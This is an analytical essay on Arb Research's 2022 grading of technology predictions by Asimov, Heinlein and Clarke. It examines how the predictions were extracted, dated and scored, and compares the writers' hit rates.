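# Arb Research's grading of technology predictions by Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke

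## Why the study was done and what counted as a prediction

In 2022 Arb Research, a small consultancy that works mainly on forecasting, AI and pandemic preparedness, collected and graded several hundred predictions by Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. Science-fiction readers call them the Big Three, the best-known English-language writers of the genre in the mid-20th century. Asimov wrote the *Foundation* novels and the robot stories, Heinlein wrote *Starship Troopers*, and Clarke wrote *2001: A Space Odyssey*. All three also wrote a lot of nonfiction, in which they often described what they expected to happen in the coming decades. Arb took its predictions from that nonfiction, compared them with what happened and marked each one right, wrong or somewhere in between. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concluded that the writers "weren't great, but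 weren't terrible either."

### The question behind the commission

Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), commissioned the study. He had been arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Many readers doubted that anyone can say much about the distant future, and did not address his arguments about AI. As Karnofsky explained in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (June 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen had raised this doubt by asking "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" and added that one should not simply pick people who are famous because they got some big things right.

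The condition matters because, when enough people guess, some will look brilliant afterwards by luck, and their record tells us little about the next person who guesses. If thoughtful people in general turn out to be very bad at forecasting, then someone who can't find the flaw in a forecast about AI still has a reason to discount it, and perhaps to work on reducing suffering today instead.

Karnofsky and a colleague at Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser, had already looked for systematic evidence on the track record of futurists, but mainly found that it is hard to judge. The new study was meant to be simpler. Karnofsky wanted a few past futurists who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, rather than, say, trends in world population. They should probably have been reasonably thoughtful about it, and they should clearly be famous for something other than having been right.

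Karnofsky chose Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke by googling "the Big Three of science fiction", a phrase he vaguely remembered. Another quick search, to see whether they had made relevant predictions, turned up a couple of articles with a few good and bad examples but nothing systematic. Karnofsky says he did not do the same exercise with anyone else and discard the results. The study is protected from cherry-picking because the three owe their fame to entertaining fiction and Arb graded their nonfiction, though the commenter Chris Lons thought it plausible that only reasonably good futurists could have become so famous.

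Karnofsky wanted to know whether the writers could make non-obvious predictions that sometimes came true. He did not ask Arb to assess how confident they had been, since judging one's own uncertainty well is a separate skill. He also suspected that the norms of the time discouraged writers from stating their uncertainty.

### From 475 files to a list of predictions

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin ran the project. They had founded Arb the year before, according to the EA Forum's entry *Arb*. They planned on six weeks but took about eight, and they hired contractors to help with the scoring. Finding the texts took five of the roughly eight person-weeks, according to Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, a 2025 attempt to redo part of the work with language models.

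Arb started with the three writers' bibliographies and collected digital copies of as many of their books, essays and interviews as it could find. It found 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction. These are probably not a random sample, because people are more likely to reprint and scan an essay that later looks prescient. The sample may therefore make the writers look slightly more accurate than they were, though it's hard to say how much, if at all.

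Arb then used pattern-matching software to search the files for sentences that sounded predictive, and people read through the material to pull out the actual claims. Arb also used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the spreadsheet of Clarke's predictions that Arb published, passages from *Profiles of the Future*, his best-known book of forecasts, start and break off in mid-sentence, as they would if a program had cut out the text around a matching phrase.

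Karnofsky then ignored the very few predictions that looked less than 30 years ahead. That left 66 graded predictions by Asimov, 67 by Heinlein and 325 by Clarke. About seven in ten are Clarke's, so a fault in his material affects any pooled figure more than a similar fault in Asimov's or Heinlein's.

These counts depend on a judgment about where one prediction ends and the next begins. One sentence in the Clarke data, about the jobs that the "descendants" of factory robots would hold by 2019, became at least five rows: undersea explorers, heavy-construction workers, crime fighters, nuclear power plant inspectors and cybernetic companions. Arb marked the first four right and the companions wrong. Another reader could have counted the whole sentence as one prediction that was partly right.

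Spicer ran into the same difficulty when using OpenAI's model o1 to extract the technology predictions from an Asimov article in the *Toronto Star*. Arb had found 14, while the model's count varied from 12 to 17 between runs. In a run that Spicer considered representative, it missed four of Arb's: a space station, a return to the Moon "in force", and two about fertility and policies to reduce it. Spicer guessed that the model had merged the two space predictions into neighbouring ones and left out the other two as unrelated to technology. That seems a fair reading of the instructions, so another sensible reader could have given Arb a noticeably different list from the same article.

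### What Arb was looking for and what it got

Arb's target was a fairly precise, dated statement about technology from a work of nonfiction. Few of the entries meet the whole description.

Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally filled one in from the same author's dated predictions.

Precision is almost as scarce. Arb called the predictions usually very vague, and observed that almost none named a technology, a measure and a year. Clarke came fairly close in *Interplanetary Flight* (1950), where he gave a checkable figure by expecting rocket motors to reach exhaust velocities of around 4 to 4.5 kilometres per second. Arb marked this right, although Clarke wrote only that such motors "may eventually" be built. A 1986 passage about military robots is near the other extreme, and ends with the advice that "we should start worrying about a higher level of values." Arb noted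 that it was "almost too vague to mean anything" but still counted it as right.

Each row of the spreadsheet pairs a short claim with the passage it came from, which adds a complication when the two differ. For example, Arb marked the claim "3D printing" right. In the passage, from *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke imagines that "we may one day have machines" that weave solid objects in three dimensions, building them up from atoms. The mark is obviously correct for the short claim but generous for the passage, because 3D printers lay down plastic and metal and do not assemble atoms.

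Arb also loosely interpreted the requirement that a prediction be about technology. It dropped statements with no bearing on technology but kept those about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. The culture group even includes a forecast that team sports would have longer games, longer seasons and smaller squads.

Spicer notes that this way of scoring has drawn some debate, and a few entries that Arb graded as unambiguously right show why. One is a string of questions about computers in professional sport. The writer asks whether the public would lose interest in sport, or in betting on it, if results became more predictable, whether enough uncertainty would remain to keep people watching, and whether fans would enjoy seeing a weak team beat the computer's forecast. A question can carry a prediction if the writer goes on to answer it. In another passage in the data, the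 writer asks whether the computer will replace the doctor and answers that it will more likely serve as a source of second opinions, which is a real forecast. The writer of the sport extract gives no such answer, and it is hard to describe a future in which the extract would have been wrong.

Two other entries marked right have a milder form of the problem. In one, the computer's capacity to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", which remains true whether or not anyone utilizes it. In the other, the writer expects the consequences of waste and pollution to become more apparent and attempts to deal with them to become more strenuous, which continues a trend that everyone could already see. The writer only hopes that technology will help to reverse the damage by 2019.

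Excluding every claim that contains "may" would be too strict, though. Popular writers of the period often phrased serious forecasts that way, and Arb did not excuse them for it. When Clarke wrote that the time "may come" when aircraft carry even the bulkiest cargo, Arb recorded it as a prediction that all freight would go by air and marked it wrong. Including hedged claims can therefore lower a writer's score as well as raise it. But open questions and safe continuations of a trend are very unlikely to be marked wrong, so each one included raises the share of correct predictions.

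### The book that Clarke mostly did not write

Karnofsky is firm that Arb never used fiction as a source. The most doubtful case is *Arthur C. Clarke's July 20, 2019: Life in the 21st Century*, a large illustrated book that Macmillan published in 1986. The title refers to the fiftieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, and several chapters are written as a day in the life of someone in 2019. The bibliographic site Author Wars, in its entry for the book, lists it as nonfiction but adds that it "defies categorization", and quotes the publisher's description on the copyright page, "a work of historical speculation."

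Much of that speculation is storytelling. The Kirkus review of *Arthur C. Clarke's July 20, 2019* describes a chapter in which a patient vaccinated against schizophrenia visits an analyst. Gizmodo's *Opening in Theaters 2019 (1986)* reprints a made-up *San Francisco Chronicle* film listing dated July 20, 2019.

Some of Arb's rows appear to come from scenes of this kind. One rests on the sentence "Halley Archer began antideath hormone therapy in 2002, at 92." Archer looks like an invented character, born around 1910 and named after Halley's comet, which passed that year. Arb treated the therapy as a prediction and marked it wrong. Another row is about the "stratocruiser", which Arb took to be a flying car. The word appears in a simile that compares unstable atoms in the body's cells to teenagers joyriding on a Saturday night, and again in a remark about traffic accidents. Arb marked that wrong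 as well, along with a passage about clubs whose members bring themselves close to death for the experience. Perhaps the writers believed in some of these details of an imagined world, but grading them as forecasts is very close to grading fiction.

A prediction told through the same kind of storytelling can also be right. In one passage, a speaker looks back on the two decades from 1973 to 1993 and finds "no tangible progress in space exploration." Arb marked this right, though thirteen of the twenty years had already passed when the book came out.

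Other writers produced most of the book, though its title suggests that Clarke wrote it and the Kirkus reviewer called the coverage "pure Clarke". Rahel Aima (2013), in *Arthur C. Clarke's July 20, 2019*, notes that the acknowledgements thank thirteen writers for their contributions, roughly one per chapter, with T. A. Heppenheimer responsible for the chapters on transportation, space and war. Aima attributes the material on robots to Douglas Colligan. Author Wars, under *July 20, 1969*, credits Robert Weil with an essay that interprets the Apollo landing from the perspective of 2019. Clarke contributed the introduction, the epilogue and the overall concept, and commented on the other writers' chapters. When *Publishers Weekly* reviewed the book favourably, Clarke protested that the review gave the unwary reader the impression "that I am the sole author."

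Clarke lent the book his name and read the chapters critically, so he had some connection to its contents. But Colligan probably wrote the sentence about the descendants of factory robots, from which Arb took at least five rows. Who wrote it may not matter much for Karnofsky's broad purpose, since Colligan and Heppenheimer were also thinking about the future and weren't especially famous for being right, but it matters a good deal if the figure is labeled "Clarke".

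The book supplies at least a tenth of Clarke's 325 predictions in Karnofsky's count. It is the source of 36 of the first 41 rows in the Clarke spreadsheet, and 34 of those 36 look at least 30 years ahead, as Karnofsky's count requires. The book's share of the whole spreadsheet is probably smaller than its share of these 41 rows, because the rows are sorted alphabetically by claim, with claims in quotation marks at the top, and the first 28 all come from this book.

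Arb marked 18 of the book's 36 rows right, 12 wrong and 6 ambiguous, so the book didn't simply drag down Clarke's score. He lost some points for the antideath hormones and stratocruisers, but gained more for plainer passages about home video players, desktop publishing and students who submit term papers by computer.

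## How each prediction was graded

For each prediction, Arb recorded whether it came true, what kind of claim it was, how difficult it was and how far ahead it looked.

The correctness grade is 2 for a prediction that was unambiguously right, 1 for an ambiguous case or near miss, and 0 for one that was unambiguously wrong. For example, Arb gave a 1 to the forecast that AI in 2019 would "be flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities", calling it "not right but not totally wrong".

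The category shows whether a prediction is about what technology can do (a tech prediction), technology and the economy, or technology and culture. Karnofsky considered the tech predictions most relevant to his question and those about culture least relevant. Some of the sorting is odd. One forecast in Clarke's 1986 book said car bodies would be plastic and composite instead of steel. Arb filed it under culture, though it filed nearly everything else about cars in that book under tech. Arb also marked the forecast wrong, so filing it under culture kept a miss out of Clarke's tech predictions.

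The horizon is the number of years between the making of a prediction and the date it is about. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5, and is the scorers' guess, decades later, at how far a prediction departed from conventional wisdom when the writer made it. Karnofsky describes the levels roughly as follows:

1. most people already knew it
2. experts agreed on it
3. speculative, but in line with the trend
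4. ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed
5. far-sighted, with no existing trend to extend

### The combined score

The spreadsheet of Clarke's predictions also combines the four into a single score. The numbers in Arb's rows fit these formulas:

- relevance = category weight × log₁₀(horizon in years)
- smartness = (correctness ÷ 2) × (difficulty ÷ 5)
- score = relevance × smartness

The category weight is 1 for tech, 0.66 for technology and the economy, and 0.33 for technology and culture. One forecast in the 1986 book was that robots would help the authorities defuse terrorist bombs by 2019. Arb classed it as a tech prediction, rated its difficulty 3, and marked it right. The horizon is 33 years, so its relevance is 1 × log₁₀(33), or 1.52. Its smartness is 1 × 0.6, and multiplying the two gives a score of 0.91.

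Because of the logarithm, extra years add little to the score of a prediction that already looks far ahead. Looking 60 years ahead instead of 30 raises the score by only about 20%. A wrong prediction scores zero however difficult it was, and a near miss scores half as much as a hit. A near miss of difficulty 4 therefore scores the same as a hit of difficulty 2. In Arb's sheet, the continuously variable car transmission (a near miss, because it exists but did not become dominant) and the robot vacuum cleaner (a hit) both score 0.61.

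The sheet also labels some predictions "impressive" or "very impressive", depending on the score. Rows that score 0.47 have no label, those at 0.61 are impressive and those at 0.91 are very impressive. Wrong predictions have a separate embarrassment figure, which fits the average of 1 ÷ difficulty and 1 ÷ log₁₀(horizon), so a miss is more embarrassing if the prediction was easy or about the near future. Rows with an embarrassment figure of 0.50 have no label, and those at 0.53 count as embarrassing.

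For a tech prediction that looks 33 years ahead, this works out as follows:

| Difficulty | Score if right | Label if right | Embarrassment if wrong | Label if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | none | 0.83 | embarrassing |
| 2 | 0.61 | impressive | 0.58 | embarrassing |
| 3 | 0.91 | very impressive | 0.50 | none |
| 4 | 1.21 | very impressive | 0.45 | none |
| 5 | 1.52 | very impressive | 0.43 | none |

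"Impressive" is a generous label for the second row, since a writer can earn it by repeating what experts already agreed on. From difficulty 3 upwards, the labels can only count in favor of a writer with this horizon.

The labels put predictions about culture at a disadvantage, because the category weight lowers their scores but doesn't affect whether a wrong one counts as embarrassing. Over 33 years, a correct prediction about culture can't score more than 0.50, even at difficulty 5. Arb marked as right the forecast that biofeedback would enter mainstream medicine, with a difficulty of 4, but it has no label. The forecast that football helmets would be attached to the rest of the uniform was wrong, with a difficulty of 2, and is labelled embarrassing. The sheet's summary tab was set up to calculate the ratio of impressive to embarrassing predictions, which will therefore look worse for a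 writer who made more predictions about culture.

None of this affects Karnofsky's hit rates, because he didn't need the combined score or the labels. He counted right, wrong and ambiguous predictions, and filtered them by category, difficulty and date. Errors in the four underlying marks do carry over into his figures.

### Judging difficulty in hindsight

Difficulty is probably the least reliable of the four. Someone who grew up with an invention may find it hard to imagine that it was ever a bold idea, and Arb had little time for the historical research needed to find out what experts thought in 1950 or 1986.

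In a passage about cars, the 1986 book predicts that there "may even be automatic collision avoidance" and that electronics will control the suspension. Arb marked both right but rated collision avoidance 2 and the suspension 4. Those ratings seem reversed, because Toyota had sold a car with electronically controlled suspension since 1983, whereas cars that brake by themselves to avoid a crash arrived only in the 2000s.

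Some failed predictions have even stranger ratings. Arb gave a 2, the level for expert consensus, to the claims that computers would be sentient by 1990, that a fusion-powered ship could reach Mars in nine days, and that surgeons would transplant part of one dog's brain into another dog. Experts in 1986 did not generally expect any of these. Perhaps the scorers used 2 as a default, or perhaps they were rating something closer to how silly the claims look now.

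Karnofsky counts only predictions rated 4 or 5 as difficult, so wildly wrong predictions rated 2 don't count against Clarke's record on difficult predictions. Some correct predictions also seem to be rated too low. In one scene from the book, a character orders a video answer that combines stock footage of the speaker with newly lip-synched words. Arb recorded this as a correct prediction of deepfakes and rated it 2. It's hard to say which kind of error is more common, so it's unclear whether better ratings would help or hurt Clarke's record.

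The difficulty ratings also differ a lot between the writers. By Karnofsky's counts, 28 of Asimov's 66 predictions are rated 4 or 5, as are 18 of Heinlein's 67, but only 28 of Clarke's 325. Clarke wrote many careful technical passages about rockets, but he also predicted sentient computers and nine-day trips to Mars, so his predictions aren't that much less ambitious than Asimov's. Different contractors may have used the scale differently, in which case comparing the three writers on their difficult predictions means little.

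Karnofsky objected when Arb lowered one rating from 4 to 3. The rating was for Clarke's 1964 prediction that communications satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Karnofsky found it more impressive than any of the Clarke predictions that still had a 4 in his strictest group (difficult, dated predictions about technology).

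Karnofsky's 4 is probably the better rating. Reaching a friend whose location you don't know requires a phone that travels with the person, and few people had one in 1964. The mention of Bali and Tahiti also seems to fit "oddly detailed". There is a case for the 3, since satellites were already relaying television and telephone calls across the Atlantic in 1962. The change took the prediction out of the strictest group, which contains only 13 of Clarke's predictions, so a one-point change in difficulty can visibly affect the result.

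### Dates that Arb supplied

When a prediction had no date, Arb generally assigned one based on the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Arb calculated an average of 37 years for Clarke, so it assigned 1987 to an undated claim from 1950 and 1997 to one from 1960. Every undated claim by Clarke therefore met Karnofsky's criterion of looking at least 30 years ahead, even if Clarke had a nearer date in mind.

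About two-thirds of the dated predictions behind Clarke's 37-year average were made in 1986 about 2019, which suggests they come from the illustrated book that other people mostly wrote. The average is therefore not really Clarke's own. Without those predictions, it is about 46 years, which would have made Clarke's undated claims from 1960 due in 2006. Judging by the same list, the book appears to supply more than half of the 325 predictions that Karnofsky counts as Clarke's.

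A nine-year difference in the date assigned to a prediction can change its grade. In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke wrote that the time "will certainly come" when surgeons can operate a world away from their patients, but he gave no date. Arb assigned 1997, marked the claim wrong and noted that remote surgery was "rare and dodgy". In 2001, surgeons in New York used a remotely controlled robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, four years after Arb's date but before 2006. Clarke also expected every hospital to be able to call on the best specialists in this way, which is still far off. A grade of 1 seems fairer than a 0.

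Arb did not always treat an imputed date as a deadline. Clarke's suggestion that the first genuine thinking machines "may be grown rather than constructed" also has an imputed date of 1997, but Arb marked it right. That makes sense only if the scorers were thinking of the neural networks of the 2010s and later, since nobody had a thinking machine in 1997. A prediction with an imputed date could be marked right because of something that happened decades later, or wrong even though it came true a few years later.

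The dates for the 1986 book have the opposite problem, because Arb sometimes used 2019 even where the text gives another year. Arb listed 2019 as the target year for "By 1990, computers had grown sentient", which makes the horizon 33 years instead of 4 and puts the claim in Karnofsky's long-range set. Arb also split a prediction that the Beta and VHS videocassette standards would last "for the next two decades or so" into two rows, and dated VHS to 2006 but Beta to 2019.

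Sometimes the writer did set a date and the prediction missed it. The 1986 book reports that engineers were working on "computers that program computers", and predicts that thousands of programmers will retrain as such machines come on the market. The passage doesn't name a year, but the whole book is about life in 2019. Arb marked the prediction wrong, which was correct for 2019. Seven years later, much of it has come true. AI models can now write whole programs, and they write much of the code at leading AI companies.

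Arb gave this passage a 0, the same mark it gave to stratocruisers and antideath hormones. That grade is reasonable for judging whether the writers could tell when a technology would arrive. It is less useful for judging whether they could tell which technologies would arrive, because it doesn't separate predictions that came true late from those that never came true.

### Disputed grades and the bounty

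Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it corrected because of their comments, and promised to log both the criticisms it accepted and those it rejected. When Karnofsky posted his article on the forum LessWrong, several readers took up the offer, and Gavin Leech replied to many of them.

In a comment on Karnofsky's post, a reader called simon challenged three of Heinlein's grades. One was for his 1949 prediction that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this wrong because it took Heinlein to mean mass space travel. Simon thought that any space travel should count, and pointed out that Heinlein wrote this eight years before Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Leech replied by quoting the surrounding lines, in which a husband tells his wife that when she is old and frail, with a bad heart, she'll "go to the Moon and like it." Simon then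 found the essay in his own copy of Heinlein's *Expanded Universe* and accepted that the context points towards mass travel, so Arb's grade holds up.

Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar network, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb had marked this right, apparently because of autopilots and a US Air Force airborne command post. Simon objected that an autopilot isn't central control, and noted that Heinlein wrote in 1980 that such a system "ought to be built". Leech agreed, and explained that Arb had caught the error earlier but corrected it in the wrong version of the data. He changed the grade to ambiguous. Simon would have called it a complete miss, which is more accurate because human controllers still direct air traffic.

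Leech and Simon never agreed on the third. Heinlein wrote that travel between planets was already on the reader's doorstep, "C.O.D. It's yours when you pay for it." Leech took "C.O.D." (cash on delivery) to mean something so cheap and ordinary that a customer needn't even pay in advance, so he read the statement as a failed prediction of commercial interplanetary travel. Simon read it as a conditional prediction that the technology would be available if someone funded it. The science-fiction writer John C. Wright, who graded the same predictions in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions* (2007), read it as Simon did.

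Simon's reading fits the second sentence better, since that sentence would be pointless if the trip were cheap. But on that reading it is unclear how to grade the claim, because no government has paid for people to travel to another planet and we can't tell what would have happened if one had. A grade of 1 would reflect that doubt.

Readers also defended a prediction of Asimov's that Arb marked wrong. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 wall screens would have replaced ordinary television sets, and that transparent cubes for three-dimensional viewing would be "making their appearance". Viewers would be able to watch a life-size ballet inside a cube from every side. Arb marked the prediction about the cubes wrong. The commenter Jiro argued for a near miss, since shops were selling 3-D televisions around 2014. Leech answered that those sets don't let viewers see the picture from different angles.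 Simon replied that Asimov expected screens to dominate and the cubes to be a novelty, and that prototypes of such cubes existed. Another reader added that a virtual-reality headset could already show a life-size ballerina in 2014. A near miss seems about right, because Asimov predicted only that the cubes would be starting to appear.

Jiro's other complaint was about Asimov's forecast that laser beams would replace "electric currents and radio waves" in communication. Jiro thought optical fibre made this at least a near miss. Leech kept the grade because Asimov mentions satellites in the same sentence and compares lasers with radio, which suggests beams sent through the open air. But Asimov names electric currents too, and fibre carrying laser light did replace copper wires on long-distance routes. This grade is probably the weakest that Arb defended in the thread.

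Leech also accepted a correction about a date. Arb had recorded Asimov as predicting in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years. A reader, Liam Donovan, found this oddly wild for Asimov. Leech checked the book and found that the section gave no date more precise than the year 3000, so he removed the prediction from the graded set. He offered simon and Donovan $10 each.

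Arb changed its grades or dates in two of these six disputes and kept them in the other four. Correcting the aircraft entry hurt Heinlein's record, while removing the space cities helped Asimov's. The bounty clearly improved the data, but Arb decided which objections to accept, and checking a row often means finding the original text, as simon did. The only explanation in many rows is the stock note "trivial ex ante", which appears beside difficulty ratings from 1 to 4 and so presumably means that the verdict seemed obvious. The odd dates for sentient computers and Beta cassettes were still in Arb's sheet after readers had collected their bounties.

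### An attempt to repeat the grading

At the forecasting organisation Sage, Spicer had a language model extract predictions from Asimov's *Toronto Star* article and grade them, which offers a small check on Arb's correctness grades. Ten of the 14 predictions Arb identified in the article had a match in the model's list, and Spicer found that 7 of those 10 had the same grade.

This test is too small to show much. If the ten were a random sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The test was also not independent, because the model's grades were generally harsher than Arb's and Spicer adjusted the instructions a few times to bring them closer. He expected more examples to raise the agreement to about 90%, but this would mainly show that a model can learn to imitate Arb's judgments, including the mistaken ones. A better test would give people or models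 the original passages and Arb's definitions, but none of Arb's grades.

Spicer did not try to reproduce the difficulty ratings, which are the weakest part of the grading. He expected them to be harder to automate than the categories.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a later Sage project, used Arb's scales to grade forecasts that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021. A human grader went through the 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. The yearly counts add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous and 7 wrong, although the table's bottom row gives 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong. The grader then tried to automate the work with OpenAI's model o3-mini. The model again merged separate predictions into one, but it also found a forecast about the growth of the chatbot market that the human had missed, even though the passage contained the word "predict". The project doesn't test any of Arb's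 grades for the Big Three, but it suggests that a second reader, human or machine, would probably have caught some of the errors in Arb's spreadsheets too.

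## How accurate the three writers were

Slightly under half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions came true, and about a third of Heinlein's. Karnofsky counted the results for four sets: all predictions for at least 30 years ahead, the tech predictions among them, the difficult ones, and the strictest set, which was difficult tech predictions with a definite date.

| Set | Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate |
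|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| All | Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| All | Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |
| Tech | Asimov | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% |
| Tech | Clarke | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% |
| Tech | Heinlein | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% |
| Difficult | Asimov | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% |
| Difficult | Clarke | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% |
| Difficult | Heinlein | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| Strictest | Asimov | 5 | 1 | 4 | 83% |
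| Strictest | Clarke | 6 | 5 | 2 | 55% |
| Strictest | Heinlein | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The strictest set, which excludes ambiguous cases and near misses, contains only six predictions by Asimov, eleven by Clarke and one by Heinlein, so its percentages mean very little.

All three writers did better on technology itself than on its effects. Subtracting the tech predictions from the total leaves those about the economy and culture. Asimov got 12 of 37 of these right (32%), Clarke 44 of 110 (40%) and Heinlein 5 of 26 (19%). Scientific American (2014) came to a similar view of Asimov's 1964 essay about the world of 2014, finding that the future of technology had been "relatively easy to foresee", while human nature had not.

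Heinlein's low overall accuracy comes from his difficult predictions. On predictions with a difficulty of 1 to 3, the three writers were almost level. Asimov was right on 13 of 31 (42%), Clarke on 115 of 253 (45%) and Heinlein on 18 of 43 (42%). Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the difficult predictions than on the easier ones, though a good difficulty scale should produce the opposite. For Clarke, this may be partly because some of his wildest failed predictions have a difficulty of only 2.

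### Why Arb's own figures are lower

Arb's report gives a strict accuracy on technology of 57% for Asimov, 48% for Clarke and 36% for Heinlein. The order matches Karnofsky's count, but each figure is lower, Asimov's by 16 points.

Part of the gap probably arises because Arb and Karnofsky treat grade 1, a near miss, differently. In the Clarke spreadsheet, Arb counts only grade 2 as "strict correct" but includes grade 1 among the resolved predictions, so a near miss lowers the strict accuracy. Karnofsky leaves near misses out. Applying Arb's rule to Karnofsky's counts gives 48% for Asimov, 43% for Clarke and 35% for Heinlein.

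That nearly reproduces Heinlein's 36% but goes too far for Asimov. Arb may have included some successful predictions that looked less than 30 years ahead, or calculated the figure before changing a few grades. Asimov would reach 57% with either 13 right out of 23 or 16 out of 28. Karnofsky's counts don't show which explanation is correct.

Arb also compared the number of impressive predictions with the number of embarrassing ones. The ratio is 1.9 for Asimov, 1 for Heinlein and 0.8 for Clarke. It is a poor guide to who was right more often, because it puts Heinlein ahead of Clarke even though Heinlein has the lower hit rate in all four sets. Part of the reason may be that a long-range miss doesn't count as embarrassing if its difficulty is 3 or higher. Of Heinlein's 41 misses, 16 have a difficulty of 4 or 5, as do 11 of Asimov's 29 but only 10 of Clarke's 148. Karnofsky's tables don't show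 how many more have a difficulty of 3.

### Counting near misses as misses

The software engineer Dan Luu, who has graded several well-known futurists himself, objects to Karnofsky's treatment of grade 1. Luu also leaves out predictions that are too ambiguous to judge, but he argues that a near miss is still a miss. Counting every grade 1 as wrong changes the hit rates as follows:

| Writer | All, grade 1 left out | All, grade 1 wrong | Tech, grade 1 left out | Tech, grade 1 wrong |
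|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 41% | 35% |

The new figures are lower bounds, because grade 1 covers unclear cases as well as near misses. In Arb's Clarke sheet, custom-made bones got a 1 as a near miss, because the technology had not advanced beyond preclinical research. The claim that television would remain the greatest source of "lowest-common-denominator programming" also got a 1, but Arb called it "essentially unfalsifiable". Luu's rule would count the bones as a miss and exclude the television claim. Under that rule, Asimov's hit rate on technology would be between 48% and 73%.

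Asimov loses the most because 8 of his 23 technology predictions, about a third, have a grade of 1, compared with 15% for both Clarke and Heinlein. His lead over Clarke on technology shrinks from 22 points to about 4.

These bounds assume Arb's other grades are correct. Luu would also mark quite a few of the "unambiguously right" predictions wrong on a strict reading, and would refuse to grade others, so a full regrading could lower the rates further.

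### Is Asimov really ahead of Clarke?

Karnofsky calls Asimov's record "quite impressive" and Clarke's "pretty solid overall", but the hit rates don't clearly favor either writer. Clarke is ahead on all predictions taken together and on the difficult ones, while Asimov is ahead on technology predictions (11 of 15 correct, against Clarke's 85 of 167) and on both of Arb's headline measures.

Asimov's choice of subjects lowered his overall accuracy. About two-thirds of his predictions are about the economy or culture, compared with 40% of Clarke's, and all three writers did badly on those subjects. If Asimov had been just as accurate on each subject but had divided his predictions between subjects as Clarke did, well over half would have been right. He seems to have been better than Clarke at predicting technology and somewhat worse at predicting its effects.

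But 15 predictions is a very small sample. The 95% interval for 11 out of 15, roughly the range of underlying hit rates that fit the result, runs from about 48% to 89%. The interval for Clarke's 85 out of 167 runs from about 43% to 58%, so the two overlap. If the writers were equally good at predicting technology, a gap this large would occur by luck about one time in ten. Two more hits for Asimov would also nearly erase Clarke's lead on difficult predictions, raising Asimov's rate from 48% to 57%, against Clarke's 58%.

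These calculations treat each prediction as an independent test, but predictions from the same essay often share an assumption, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The *Toronto Star* article that Spicer reanalyzed supplied 14 of Asimov's predictions, including a space station and a return to the Moon, which both depended on how much governments would spend on space. Karnofsky's four Asimov examples all come from the 1964 essay. Asimov's 11 out of 15 is therefore weaker evidence than the interval suggests.

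The same caution applies to Clarke, but his sample is much larger. Heinlein's weakness on difficult predictions is easier to believe, because he got only 1 out of 17 right, and the interval for his success rate is about 1% to 27%. The data support ranking him last on difficult predictions, but they aren't enough to rank Asimov and Clarke against each other.

Karnofsky prefers Asimov mostly because he found Asimov's correct predictions more detailed and less obvious than Clarke's. He points out that a hit rate of about half could be impressive or no better than flipping a coin, depending on how hard the predictions were.

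### Asimov's hits and misses

In his 1964 essay in *The New York Times*, Asimov imagined a visit to the World's Fair of 2014. He wrote that by then "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars", with a manned expedition in the works. Arb marked this right, and it was a restrained forecast for a science-fiction writer during the race to the Moon. Leech quotes it after recalling how often he smirked at a claim and then realized it was true under a different name.

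Asimov was also right that telephone callers would see each other on a screen and could use it "for studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books." Karnofsky thinks this prediction would have been impressive even in 2004. AT&T was demonstrating a video telephone at the 1964 fair, so predicting video calls was less bold than it now looks, and less bold than predicting that people would read books on the same screen.

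The website Open Culture reprints more of the essay, including Asimov's prediction that the robots of 2014 would "neither be common nor very good". He predicted a world population of 6.5 billion, and the actual figure was a little over 7 billion. He was much further off about household appliances, which he thought would have no electric cords because they would run on radioisotope batteries. Many appliances are now cordless, but they use ordinary rechargeable batteries.

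The only miss in Asimov's strictest set of predictions seems to be his forecast that ground travel would increasingly take place "a foot or two off the ground."

Asimov also expected machines to take over most routine work, leaving a "society of enforced leisure" in which boredom was a serious disease. Vice suggests that he assumed people whose work had changed would have a safety net because social programs were relatively strong in his day. That explanation fits his low hit rate outside technology, since a forecaster can guess correctly what machines will do without knowing who will receive the money they save.

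### Clarke's hits and misses

Clarke's most impressive hit is probably his 1964 forecast that communications satellites would let people do business from Tahiti or Bali. Karnofsky takes "do business" to mean something like making a business call. If Clarke meant that people would be as productive working from Bali as from London, the claim is harder to grade.

In 1950, Clarke thought it fairly certain that unmanned rockets with television equipment would make the first surveys of the planets, without trying to land. Arb marked this right, but Karnofsky doesn't find it very bold, and says that many of Clarke's hits amount to saying that progress won't be too exciting. That seems a little harsh for a prediction made seven years before Sputnik. Clarke was wrong only in expecting the craft to go into orbit, whereas the first ones flew past.

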